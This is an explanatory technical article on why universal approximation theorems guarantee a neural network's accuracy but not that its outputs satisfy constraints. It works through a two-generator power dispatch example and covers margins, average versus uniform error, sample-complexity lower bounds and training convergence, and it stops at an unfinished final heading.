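# Why universal approximation guarantees accuracy but not constraint satisfaction in learned models

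## What does the universal approximation theorem promise, and what is a constraint?

A universal approximation theorem states that, for any function of a given kind and any tolerance, a particular family of models contains one whose outputs stay within that tolerance of the function's. Mathematicians proved the best-known such theorems for neural networks around 1989. People often cite them to explain why a network can serve as a surrogate, which is a learned model that stands in for a slow solver, a simulator or an unknown function.

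Many of the functions that surrogates replace satisfy constraints. A schedule for power stations has to match demand, and a simulated gas should not gain or lose mass. The classical theorems concern only the distance between two functions, so a network can closely approximate a function that satisfies a constraint and still violate it.

### An example with two generators

Suppose a small grid has two generators, A and B, and demand d varies between 50 and 180 megawatts (MW). Each generator can produce anything from 0 to 100 MW, and power from A is cheaper. The cheapest schedule that meets demand runs A as far as demand requires, up to its limit, and leaves the rest to B:

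A = min(d, 100), B = d − A.

At a demand of 80 MW, A produces 80 MW and B produces nothing. At 150 MW, A produces 100 MW and B produces 50 MW. This map from demand to a pair of outputs is the target function, which the model should reproduce. This example is simple enough to solve without a neural network, but a real grid can have hundreds of generators and a limit on every line. Finding the cheapest schedule then takes an optimisation solver, and a network trained on the solver's past answers can produce a schedule faster.

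### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. In the simplest kind, with one hidden layer, each unit (or neuron) takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units produce. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

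F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where x is the list of inputs and m, the number of units, is the width. Training adjusts the numbers a, w and b. Two common choices of σ are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. A deep network feeds the results of one hidden layer into another, and a network with several outputs has a separate set of final weights for each.

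Two ReLU units are enough for the generators. One computes max(0, d), which is d, and the other computes max(0, d − 100). The first minus the second gives A, and the second gives B. At d = 150 the two units produce 150 and 50, so the network correctly outputs 100 and 50.

That exact match is possible only because the target happens to consist of straight pieces. No finite network of sigmoid units can reproduce A exactly, because a finite sum of smooth curves is smooth and the graph of A has a corner at 100 MW. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, wrote that demanding exact representation in general "is asking for too much", and he settled for approximation.

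### The classical theorems

Let f be any continuous function on the unit cube, where each of the n inputs lies between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive tolerance. Let σ be any continuous function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. Cybenko proved that there is a network G with one hidden layer of σ units such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

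Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for σ that is non-decreasing but may be discontinuous. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that if σ is piecewise continuous and locally bounded, the networks can approximate every continuous function if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because if σ has degree k, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units it has. The constants b also matter, because without them units such as sin(w·x) produce only odd functions, and no sum of those comes close to a cosine.

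Mukherjee and Talukdar give an elementary proof for a single input that applies directly to generator A. The output of A never changes by more than 1 MW when demand changes by 1 MW. We divide the 130 MW range of demand into 130 intervals of 1 MW and give each interval a unit that switches from 0 to 1 at its left end. The first unit's weight is A's starting output of 50, and each later unit's weight is the rise in A's output between the left end of the previous interval and the left end of its own. The weighted sum is a staircase that equals A's output at the left end of each interval and is never off by more than 1 MW. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 MW this way takes 1,300 units.

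With more inputs the intervals become boxes, and the number of units grows like (1/δ)ⁿ for boxes of side δ and n inputs. Dividing each of ten inputs into ten intervals gives ten billion boxes. The survey also covers constructions that need far fewer units for smooth functions, so these counts are not lower bounds, but they give an idea of how large "some network" may be.

Cybenko's own proof is by contradiction and contains no such recipe. Suppose that these networks cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well. Two standard theorems of functional analysis then yield a way of weighting the points of the cube, with positive and negative weights that are not all zero, so that every possible neuron averages to exactly zero. A neuron with very large weights outputs nearly 0 on one side of a flat cut through the cube and nearly 1 on the other, so the weighting must assign a total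 of zero to each side of every cut. A Fourier argument shows that only the all-zero weighting does that, which is a contradiction. This completes the proof without identifying any values of a, w or b.

### What the theorem does and does not assert

In the theorem, the choice of network depends on both the function and the error tolerance. A tighter tolerance may require a different, larger network, and none of these networks needs to have zero error. The theorem does not guarantee that every large network is accurate, only that an accurate one exists. Cybenko does not limit the number of units or the size of the weights, and Hornik and colleagues state explicitly that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires.

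The guarantee also applies only within the domain, which must be compact (closed and bounded), like the range from 50 to 180 MW. If demand reaches 200 MW, a network that satisfies the theorem on that range may output any value.

Finally, the theorem guarantees that an accurate network exists but does not provide a way to train one. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues concluded optimistically from their result that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. These are reasonable explanations for inaccuracy, but they do not cover a network that is accurate and still exceeds a generator's limit.

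### Uniform and average error

Cybenko's inequality holds for every x, so it bounds the largest error over all inputs in the domain, called the uniform error or the sup norm of the error. Most training procedures instead use an average error, such as the mean squared error. The related Lᵖ norm takes the p-th power of the error at each input, integrates over all inputs and takes the p-th root.

Mean absolute error and uniform error can differ a great deal. Suppose a model reproduces generator A perfectly except near d = 170, where its output has a triangular spike 20 MW high and 2.6 MW wide at the base. The uniform error is 20 MW, but the mean absolute error is only 0.2 MW, because the spike's area of 26 MW² is averaged over the 130 MW range. If the spike were ten times narrower, the mean would drop to 0.02 MW and the uniform error would still be 20 MW. A small uniform error does guarantee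 a small mean error, since an average can't exceed the largest value.

Some early theorems bound only something like the average error. For targets that jump, such as a yes-or-no classification, Cybenko shows that the total volume of badly handled inputs can be as small as one likes, but he warns that the result "does not guarantee their location". Hornik and colleagues have a version in which two functions count as close if they differ significantly on only a small fraction of the inputs that occur. That offers a grid operator little reassurance, because peak demand is rare and is also when the generators are nearest to their limits.

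The distinction reappears in the modern theorem for deep, narrow networks. In *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) fixed the width and let the number of layers grow. They proved that ReLU networks can approximate every Lᵖ function, in the Lᵖ norm, if and only if the width is at least max(input dimension + 1, output dimension). An Lᵖ function is one for which the integral of |f|ᵖ is finite, and its domain here can be the whole of space. Their construction cuts each input to a fixed number of binary digits and joins all the digits into one number. It then maps this number to a second one that contains the digits of the desired output, and splits that into the separate outputs. Because everything passes through a single number, the network never has to carry all inputs and all outputs side by side.

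The generators have one input and two outputs, so the formula gives a width of 2, but it fails for uniform error in these dimensions. Park and colleagues show that with one input between 0 and 1 and two outputs, ReLU networks need width 3, because there is a continuous curve in the plane that no width-2 network of any depth can follow closely everywhere. (The generator schedule is not such a curve, as the two-unit network shows.) *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) shows that on a bounded domain the width needed for average error is max(input dimension, output dimension, 2). It also extends the gap between average and uniform error to other dimensions by showing that uniform approximation needs a width of at least the output dimension plus one whenever the output dimension is larger than the input dimension and at most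 twice as large. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends the average-error result to a very broad class of activation functions, including the sigmoid.

Two papers on constrained networks, *HardNet* by Min and Azizan (2024) and *CAffNet* by Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), quote the result of Park and colleagues as background. That result bounds the average error, and this matters to anyone who cares about limits.

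### What counts as a constraint

A constraint is a condition that a model's outputs have to meet. For a given input x, the outputs that meet all the conditions form the feasible set, C(x). When the conditions are linear, *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) defines it as

C(x) = { y : G(x)y = g(x), H(x)y ≤ h(x) },

with equalities on the left and inequalities on the right. For the generators, C(d) contains every pair (A, B) with A + B = d and both outputs between 0 and 100. At d = 150 these pairs form a line segment from (50, 100) to (100, 50), and the target picks the end with the most power from A.

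Zhao and colleagues point out that an equality such as A + B = d can be written as two inequalities, A + B ≤ d and A + B ≥ d. *HardNet++* (2026) does the same by setting a constraint's upper and lower bounds equal. The violation is the amount by which an output breaks a constraint, and it is zero if the constraint holds. If demand is 150 MW and a model outputs A = 102 and B = 50, it violates the limit on A and the balance with demand by 2 MW each.

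Constraints also differ in whether they change with the input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives the limits of an actuator, the part of a machine that carries out a command, as an example of a feasible set that is the same for every input. The generators' limits are also fixed. The balance with demand is input-dependent, since it defines a different line for each d.

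A further difference lies in how many outputs a constraint ties together.

| Constraint | Form | Fixed or input-dependent | What it ties together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ A ≤ 100 | Inequality | Fixed | A single output |
| A + B = d | Equality | Input-dependent | Two outputs for the same input |
| A never falls when demand rises (monotonicity) | Inequality | The same rule for every pair of inputs | Outputs for two different inputs |
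| A simulated gas keeps its total mass from one step to the next (conservation) | Equality | Depends on the previous state | Outputs at successive times |

Monotonicity can't be expressed as one feasible set per input, because checking it requires comparing two schedules. Conservation over time can be, if the inputs include the previous state, but a simulator feeds its own outputs back in, so the rule has to hold along the whole run.

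"Hard" and "soft" describe how a designer enforces a constraint. The designer makes every output satisfy a hard constraint, either through the form of the model or through a step applied to its output. Min and Azizan note that some ordinary components already do this. For example, a sigmoid keeps a number between 0 and 1, so setting generator A's output to 100 times a sigmoid keeps it within its limits whatever the weights. A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss, such as a multiple of |A + B − d|. It encourages the model to balance supply and demand but doesn't guarantee that any particular output will. A designer can enforce the same physical requirement either way, and the grid must meet it in both cases.

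Meeting the constraints is easy if accuracy does not matter. In Min and Azizan's example, an output must stay below 1, and a model can satisfy this by returning the same small number for every input. For this reason they, like Zhao and colleagues, prove approximation theorems with the constraints built in. Splitting demand evenly between the generators is an equally trivial solution. Each produces between 25 and 90 MW, which respects both limits and matches demand at every d from 50 to 180, but when demand is 100 this schedule is 50 MW away from the cheapest one.

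## Why can a model that is arbitrarily close to a safe function still be unsafe?

A model can nearly reproduce the cheapest schedule and still break the generators' limits. Suppose a network's output for each of the two generators is never off by more than 0.5 MW. At a demand of 150 MW, it may output A = 100.5 and B = 50.5 instead of 100 and 50. Generator A is then 0.5 MW over its 100 MW limit, and the two generators together produce 1 MW more than demand. Reducing the maximum error to 0.05 MW per generator would still allow an overload of 0.05 MW and an imbalance of 0.1 MW.

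### What closeness implies

The distance from an output y to the feasible set C(x) is the distance from y to the nearest permitted point. The target value f(x) is itself a permitted point, so the nearest one is no farther away than f(x). If a network F has a uniform error of at most ε, then for every input x

distance from F(x) to C(x) ≤ |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

In *Universal Approximation Under Constraints Is Possible with Transformers*, Kratsios, Liu and colleagues (2021) make this argument for models that must minimise a loss over a set K of permitted outputs. The classical theorems guarantee a network whose output is always within ε of a minimiser. Every minimiser is in K, so the output is within ε of K, but "there is no reason to believe" that it is in K. Zhao and colleagues write in *CAffNet* that universal approximation theorems "provide no guarantees regarding constraint satisfaction".

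Two small networks show that closeness alone can't guarantee more than this. Suppose the exact two-unit network for the generators gains a third unit that outputs 1 at every demand. If that unit is used to raise A by 0.5 MW, the new network is within 0.5 MW of the target everywhere, but it overloads A at every demand above 99.5 MW. If the unit is used instead to lower A by 0.5 MW and raise B by 0.5 MW, the network is exactly as close to the target, but it matches demand and keeps both generators within their limits at every demand from 50 to 180 MW. A theorem that guarantees only a network within some tolerance gives no reason to expect the safe one.

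### Targets that stay away from the limit

A close approximation is safe if the target f stays far enough inside the constraints. Suppose that for every input x in the domain, every point within ε of f(x) belongs to the permitted set C(x). Then any network F with a uniform error of at most ε satisfies the constraints at every input, because F(x) is always within ε of f(x).

For example, suppose both generators feed a cable that can carry 182 MW. The target never sends more than 180 MW through it, which leaves 2 MW of slack. If each generator's output is off by at most 1 MW, the total is off by at most 2 MW and the cable is safe. More generally, for a linear constraint a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ ≤ b, errors of up to ε in each output can raise the left side by as much as (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)ε, so the target needs at least that much slack. *DeepOPF+* (2020) does the corresponding calculation for a grid in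 which a network predicts the generators' outputs. A matrix describing how each generator's power spreads over the lines converts the prediction errors into errors in the line flows, and the one generator that balances the system absorbs the remaining error.

If a continuous target f stays strictly inside a fixed feasible set on a compact domain, there is always a positive margin, because the distance from f(x) to the boundary of the set is continuous and positive and therefore has a positive minimum. Universal approximation then guarantees a network that satisfies the constraints, as long as the tolerance is below that minimum. This can fail on an unbounded domain. The function 1/(1 + x²) is positive everywhere but gets arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive tolerance guarantees that an approximation is also positive.

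### Why the best answers lie on the limit

A constraint is active when the target meets it with no margin. For grid dispatch, *Machine Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) defines this as a variable being at its maximum or minimum allowed value. Of the two generators, B is at its minimum of zero whenever demand is 100 MW or less, and A is at its maximum whenever demand is 100 MW or more. Some limit is therefore active at every demand, so no positive margin exists.

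Minimising cost causes this. Moving a megawatt from B to A saves money, so the cheapest schedule leaves no more to move, either because B has no more output to shift or because A is at capacity. The same reasoning holds for any linear cost that varies over the feasible set. From a point with room in every direction, a small step in the right direction lowers the cost, so that point can't be optimal. A surrogate for an optimisation solver usually has a target on the boundary, though other targets can have room to spare, such as the setting of a heater with more than enough power to hold a room at 20 degrees.

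Min and Azizan warn that violations are most likely where the target barely meets its constraints. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier networks for grid dispatch could break inequality limits "especially when the constraints are binding" (active). Constraints are often binding when the grid is under heavy load.

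Greater accuracy makes violations smaller but not always rarer. A network with uniform error ε can break the upper limit on A only where the target has less than ε of slack, at demands above 100 − ε. A network that always sets A too high by ε breaks the limit at all of these demands. Reducing ε from 5 MW to 0.005 MW makes its worst overload a thousand times smaller, but the share of the demand range with overloads falls only from 65% to just under 62%, because the limit is active over the whole range from 100 to 180 MW.

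Reducing a model's error may barely reduce the number of limits it breaks. *Learning to Solve the AC-OPF using Sensitivity-Informed Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Kekatos and Giannakis, 2021) compares two networks trained on ten solved cases from a standard 39-bus test grid (a bus is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect). One learned only the optimal settings, while the other also learned how those settings change with demand. The second network's mean squared error was about one seventh of the first's, and its mean violation about one third. Yet it broke an average of 2.52 limits per case, against 2.61 for the first, counting every relative violation above one millionth. On a 118-bus grid, both networks consistently broke several limits that were active in every case. On a 200-bus grid, however, the more accurate network broke about half as many limits as the other.

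### Equalities leave no room

At a demand of 150 MW, the schedules that meet demand lie on the line A + B = 150. Any deviation from this line upsets the balance. The feasible set has no interior, so an equality constraint is active at every input, whatever the target. Errors also add up across outputs. If 300 generators each produce 0.5 MW too much, the grid has a surplus of 150 MW, even though each prediction looks accurate. Errors with opposite signs partly cancel, but the balance is exact only where they cancel completely. According to *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), under certain assumptions, training a large network with smooth activations almost surely yields one that violates such an equality at almost every input.

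A designer can guarantee that a linear equality holds by having the network predict fewer outputs. If the network predicts only generator A's output and a separate step computes generator B's as B = d − A, supply always equals the demand d. But any error in A passes to B, so the outputs can still violate an inequality. At a demand of 80 MW, a prediction of A = 80.5 MW gives B = −0.5 MW, and a generator can't produce a negative amount.

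### Making room for error

For inequalities, a designer can create the missing margin by moving the target. If only the generators' limits matter, and not the balance, the designer can move each generator's scheduled output 0.5% of the way towards 50 MW, the middle of its range. A schedule of 100 MW becomes 99.75 MW, and a schedule of zero becomes 0.25 MW. Every value is now at least 0.25 MW from both limits. A network within 0.25 MW of this new target respects the limits everywhere and is within 0.5 MW of the original target.

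This works for any fixed convex set with an interior, where convex means that the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted. Let c be a point with room r in every direction, and replace f(x) by (1 − τ)f(x) + τc for a small positive τ. The new target has room of at least τr, because mixing f(x) in the same proportions with any point within r of c gives another permitted point. If f(x) is never farther than D from c, the target moves by at most τD, which can be made as small as needed by shrinking τ. So even when the original target touches the boundary, some of the networks close to it satisfy the inequalities at every input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* uses this shrinking step in a proof about such targets.

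Zhao, Pan and colleagues turn the idea into a training method. They eliminate the equality constraints, tighten the inequality limits and train the network on solutions of the tightened problem. For the two generators, a margin of 0.5 MW gives the target A = min(d − 0.5, 99.5), with B making up the rest. Any network that predicts A to within 0.5 MW then keeps both generators within their real limits. However, at every demand, the target takes half a megawatt from the more expensive generator that the cheaper one could have supplied. Too large a margin can also make the problem unsolvable. For example, the two generators could not supply 180 MW if each had to stay more than 10 MW below its maximum. Zhao, Pan and colleagues therefore first calculate how far they can tighten the limits while every input still has a solution.

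The margin has to cover the largest error, which designers often don't know. *DeepOPF+* acknowledges that tight worst-case bounds on a network's prediction error are difficult to find in practice. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) relies on estimates instead. Its network had an error of about 0.0000017, and the simplified voltage model used alongside it had an error of about 0.01, so most of the margin was there to cover the voltage model. With limits tightened to cover both errors, the voltages never left their permitted range in the experiments.

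### When only the average error is small

All of these guarantees need a bound on the uniform error. Suppose a target stays 5 units below its limit at every input between 0 and 1. A network matches it exactly, except on a stretch one millionth long, where its output is 10 units too high. The mean error is 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001, and on that stretch the network exceeds the limit by 5 units. (A continuous network needs steep sides to this spike, but they can be so narrow that they add almost nothing to the mean.)

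This affects how to read Min and Azizan's warning, which follows both a theorem about uniform error and the average-error result of Park and colleagues. When the uniform error is bounded, the danger is indeed where the target barely meets its constraints. When only the average error is bounded, the output can fall any distance outside the feasible set, even where the target is well inside it.

A small average error limits how often large errors occur. If the mean error is e, the share of inputs with an error of at least m can't exceed e/m, since otherwise those inputs alone would push the mean above e. In the example, at most two millionths of the inputs can have an error of 5 or more. The average error therefore limits the frequency of violations but not their size when the target has a margin, and limits neither when the target is on the boundary. Even rare violations eventually occur.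 A controller that receives ten random inputs a second, spread evenly over the interval, would receive one from the bad stretch about once every 28 hours, and more often if the inputs cluster near that stretch.

### Slopes and conservation laws

Some constraints concern how an output changes. The output of generator A, for instance, should never fall when demand rises. A small uniform error says very little about this, because a tiny ripple can be very steep. Let f be any differentiable function and add a ripple to it:

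F(x) = f(x) + ε sin(x/ε²).

The ripple never exceeds ε in size, so F is within ε of f. The ripple's slope is (1/ε) cos(x/ε²), so the slope of F differs from that of f by up to 1/ε. The slope can be off by 10 when ε = 0.1 and by 100 when ε = 0.01.

If f(x) = x, then F falls on about 47% of a long interval when ε = 0.1 and on nearly 50% when ε = 0.01, so the closer approximation breaks monotonicity slightly more often. Ordinary networks can do this too, since a network that follows the rippled function closely enough must fall between each peak and the next trough. Closeness does limit how far the output can drop. If f never decreases and x₁ < x₂, then F(x₂) is at least F(x₁) − 2ε. That bound may be enough when only the output matters, but it doesn't help when the slope is needed.

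*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) tests six methods of fitting an increasing curve to 100 noisy observations. An ordinary network without any constraint had the lowest training error, but its curve sloped the wrong way on about 24% of the interval, and none of its 100 training runs produced an increasing curve. The test was deliberately difficult because the observations came from a function that falls slightly in the middle. Some of the wrong slopes therefore reflect the data and the noise, not only the fact that accurate values don't guarantee accurate slopes.

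Conservation laws often involve slopes as well. For gas in a pipe, let ρ be the mass per metre and q the mass flowing past a point each second. If no gas leaks, then

∂ρ/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0,

which states that the mass in a short piece of pipe changes only by what flows in and out. If a surrogate has the right ρ but its q is off by the ripple ε sin(x/ε²), the left side becomes (1/ε) cos(x/ε²). Mass then appears and vanishes along the pipe at rates of up to 1/ε per metre. Over a longer piece most of this cancels, because only the flow errors at the two ends count, and together they are at most 2ε.

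Energy need not cancel in this way. The elastic energy of a slightly stretched string depends on the square of its slope. A straight string has a slope of zero, but a ripple with ε = 0.01 has a mean squared slope of 5,000. In *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2026) cite this kind of error as their reason for seeking stronger theorems. They write that accuracy in an Lᵖ norm offers "essentially no control over derivatives".

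The stronger theorems use a Sobolev norm, which combines the error in a function with the errors in its derivatives up to some order. *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (2025) restates Hornik's theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate a function and its derivatives up to order m, with the errors averaged over the inputs. The theorem assumes that the activation function is not constant and that it and its derivatives up to order m are bounded. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (2026) notes that a network with a smooth activation can do this uniformly on a compact set. Li and colleagues prove that a network of fixed size can approximate a function and its first derivatives to any tolerance, if the function's slopes don't jump and the network uses a special activation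 function that zigzags for positive inputs. Their bound on the width is 64 units for one input and about 611 million for ten.

These theorems rule out the ripple, but slopes have the same boundary problem. Above 100 MW, the output of generator A is constant, so its slope is zero, the smallest value that monotonicity allows. A network whose slope is within ε of zero can decline at rate ε all the way to 180 MW. If the target rose everywhere with a slope greater than ε, the margin argument would apply to the slopes, so the network would have to rise too. Generator A also has a corner at 100 MW, where its slope jumps from 1 to 0. The slope of a smooth network can't jump, so it must be off by at least about 0.5 somewhere near the corner, however large the network is.

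### Does a tiny violation matter?

Small constraint violations often don't matter in practice. Conventional solvers also satisfy constraints only up to a tolerance. In *A Learning-boosted Quasi-Newton Method for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020), a network sometimes produced smaller mean violations than the conventional solver, for instance on a 30-bus grid. According to the paper, this was probably because the network had learned from solutions computed to a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, while the solver in the test stopped at 10⁻⁴. *DCEmbed* (2026), a method for optimising over trained networks, counts a candidate as feasible once its violation is below a chosen tolerance. In one problem in *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025), the solutions included slightly negative chemical concentrations, which are physically impossible. The largest violation was 0.012, less than the experimental uncertainty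 in the data behind the model. Even *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* grants that satisfying a constraint within a tolerance is often enough.

If engineers accept a tolerance δ, the distance argument becomes a guarantee. The feasible set then includes every point within δ of the original set, so any network with a uniform error of at most δ is acceptable, even if the target lies on the original boundary or the constraint is an equality. This fully answers the objection for constraints on the output itself, provided someone has established the uniform error. A low average test error does not establish it, and in *LUMINA* (2026) a model trained on squared error had violations that were far from tiny on larger grids.

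Other rules allow no violation, however small. Kratsios and colleagues mention solvency requirements for financial firms, where even a small breach brings large and immediate fines. They also mention problems whose answers must be whole numbers. If the question is how many generators to switch on, 2.98 is not a usable answer, although it is close to 3. Wiedemann and colleagues describe a model that prices options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price. Even slightly inconsistent prices can permit arbitrage, a riskless profit from trading the contracts against one another. They also describe the barrier certificate, a function that proves a controlled system can never enter a dangerous state. The proof requires certain inequalities to hold at every point, so a learned certificate that only nearly satisfies them does not prove that the system is safe.

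Errors that are within tolerance at each step can also add up to exceed it over many steps. A simulated gas that gains 0.001% of its mass at each step doubles its mass after about 69,000 steps.

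## Does training deliver the accuracy that the theorem says exists?

Margins and tolerances protect a grid only if someone knows the trained network's uniform error. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with a small uniform error exists. To obtain that network, a designer also needs enough data to distinguish it from worse ones and a training procedure that finds it, and either can be lacking even though the theorem holds.

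Suppose an engineer solves the two-generator problem at every whole megawatt of demand from 50 to 180, which gives 131 training samples. The exact two-unit network fits them all. Now add three ReLU units to the output for generator A:

40·max(0, d − 150) − 80·max(0, d − 150.5) + 40·max(0, d − 151).

This sum is zero up to 150 MW, climbs to 20 at 150.5 MW and is zero again from 151 MW onwards. Both networks fit all 131 samples perfectly, but at a demand of 150.5 MW the larger one sets A to 120 MW, 20 MW above its limit. The training error therefore gives no reason to prefer the safe network.

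More samples would help. With a sample every half megawatt, an equally steep spike can reach only 10 MW. Halving the spacing this way doubles the number of samples for a single input. If the network receives ten separate loads instead of one total, halving the spacing for each load multiplies the number of samples by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

### How many samples does a small uniform error take?

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, turned this problem into a lower bound that applies to every possible training method. They assume that the target is itself a ReLU network, with d inputs between 0 and 1 and L layers of width up to 3d, and that none of its weights exceeds c in size. The method may choose m inputs one at a time, each depending on the answers so far, and it receives the exact target value at each. It may also use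 randomness and unlimited computing time. If it guarantees a uniform error of at most ε for every such target, then

m ≥ ( cᴸ(3d)ᴸ⁻¹ / (1536·d·ε) )ᵈ.

With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of up to 2 and a tolerance of 1/1024, this comes to about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Stricter limits on the weights reduce the constant but leave the exponent d unchanged.

The proof uses spikes like the one above. It divides the input space into small cubes, with somewhat more cubes than samples. Wherever the method places its samples, at least one cube contains none, and some ReLU network outputs a bump inside that cube and zero everywhere else. The method receives only zeros, so it produces the same approximation for this network as for one that outputs zero everywhere. The error of that approximation on one of the two is at least half the height of the bump. Choosing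 the samples at random doesn't avoid the problem, because on a fine enough grid at least half of the cubes are empty. The factor cᴸ appears because each layer can multiply the steepness of the layer before it, which allows taller bumps in the same space.

Sampling the target on a grid and using one sampled value throughout each cell achieves the best possible exponent. The limit on the weights also limits how steep the target can be, so this method reaches a uniform error of ε with at most (C/ε)ᵈ samples for some constant C. This constant is larger than the one in the lower bound, and Berner and colleagues suspect that neither is optimal.

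By contrast, standard results in learning theory show that the number of samples needed to reach a fixed mean squared error grows only polynomially with d. A narrow bump that the samples miss adds little to this average error.

The general form of the theorem also covers narrower networks. With 50 units per layer and at least 16 inputs, the smallest uniform error that any method can guarantee from m samples falls no faster than m^(−1/16). Halving this bound takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many samples.

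Berner and colleagues also ran 8,640 training experiments, in which networks learned from samples of randomly generated "teacher" networks with one or three inputs. The largest errors were clearly above the average. With one input, the largest errors seemed to level off as the number of samples grew from 100 to 100,000. In one run with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, compared with a mean of 0.00024, because the teacher had narrow spikes between the samples. A separate network, trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve, had a mean error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19.

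The lower bound is a worst-case result: every training method fails on some target, but that target may not resemble any real grid or molecule. Knowledge about the target can also make the bound inapplicable. For example, the output of generator A never falls when demand rises, and it never rises faster than demand. If the engineer forces the network to obey the same two rules, 131 samples are enough for a uniform error of 0.5 MW. Every demand is within 0.5 MW of a sample where the network matches the generator's output, and from there both outputs can only move in the same direction, by at most 0.5 MW. Training is hardest to guarantee when the designer knows only that some network can represent the target.

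### Small networks can need many samples

A function that a small ReLU network can approximate may still be hard to learn from samples. Polynomials largely avoid this problem, since a polynomial with n coefficients takes about n samples to determine. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) considers all functions that ReLU networks with n non-zero weights can approximate to within n^(−α), for every n. A large α means that small networks are very accurate. The paper shows that, however large α is, the best uniform error that any method can guarantee from N samples falls no faster than about N^(−1/d), where d is the input dimension.

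If α is 2, a network with 1,000 weights can be accurate to one millionth. But with ten inputs, every tenfold reduction in the guaranteed error can take ten billion times as many samples. For errors in an Lᵖ norm, the guaranteed error can shrink no faster than N^(−1/p − 1/d). For the root mean square error (p = 2) and many inputs, this is close to N^(−1/2), the rate for a simple random average.

The paper extends these limits to neural operators, networks that map one function to another, such as the temperature across a room now to the temperature an hour later. For these networks, no method can guarantee that the uniform error shrinks as fast as an inverse power of N, however small the power. Grohs and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the limited information in the samples, not what the networks can represent.

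### Smooth networks and rounding

The bumps in these proofs require a network that outputs exactly zero almost everywhere. This is easy with ReLU units but impossible with tanh, a smooth activation, because a tanh network that outputs zero throughout some region outputs zero everywhere.

*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) uses this to prove a much more encouraging result. For a tanh network with P parameters, the exact outputs at almost any 2P + 1 inputs determine the whole function. The result also covers approximate agreement within any bounded set of these networks that stays away from those with redundant units, such as two identical units in one layer. For each such set, there is a constant δ > 0 such that if two networks in the set differ by at most e at the sampled inputs, they differ by at most e/δ anywhere in the domain.

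This applies to any continuous target, even one that no network in the set matches exactly. The network with the smallest maximum error at the samples has a uniform error of at most 1 + 2/δ times the best possible in the set. So a number of samples proportional to the network's size is enough to get within a fixed factor of the best approximation. But δ may be extremely small, which would make this factor extremely large. Grohs and Trödler also prove that projected gradient descent finds the right weights from exact samples, but only if it starts close enough to those weights.

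Rounding brings back the original barrier. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) assumes that the computer rounds every value below a tiny threshold to zero. A tanh network can then produce a bump whose tails the computer rounds to zero. In the paper's example, the networks have 15 inputs, 12 layers of weights, a width of 45 and weights of up to 2, and the threshold is 10⁻⁶⁹. Even with 10⁷¹ samples, every method has a uniform error of at least 0.49 on some such network.

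These networks have 21,466 parameters, so 42,933 exact samples would almost always be enough to determine a network. The two results are compatible because the bump's tails are tiny but not zero. Two networks can differ by only 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ at every sample and by about 0.5 elsewhere, which indicates how large 1/δ can be.

### Does gradient descent find the best fit?

Even with sufficient data, training still has to find the right weights. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, prove that training a large ReLU network usually fails to reach the lowest possible training error. The probability of failure approaches 1 exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small batches of data, and many of its variants,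 including the popular Adam method.

Some units start with random weights that make them output zero for every input in the domain. Small changes to those weights have no effect on the output, so gradient descent does not change them. If the training error is not already zero, setting those weights by hand could reduce it. The theorem therefore assumes that no network of the given size fits the data exactly and that all the inputs are different.

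Training may still succeed by reaching an error close to the minimum, as Do and colleagues stress, so the theorem doesn't explain large failures. Reaching the minimum wouldn't guarantee safety either, since the network with the 20 MW spike has a training error of zero, the lowest possible.

### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

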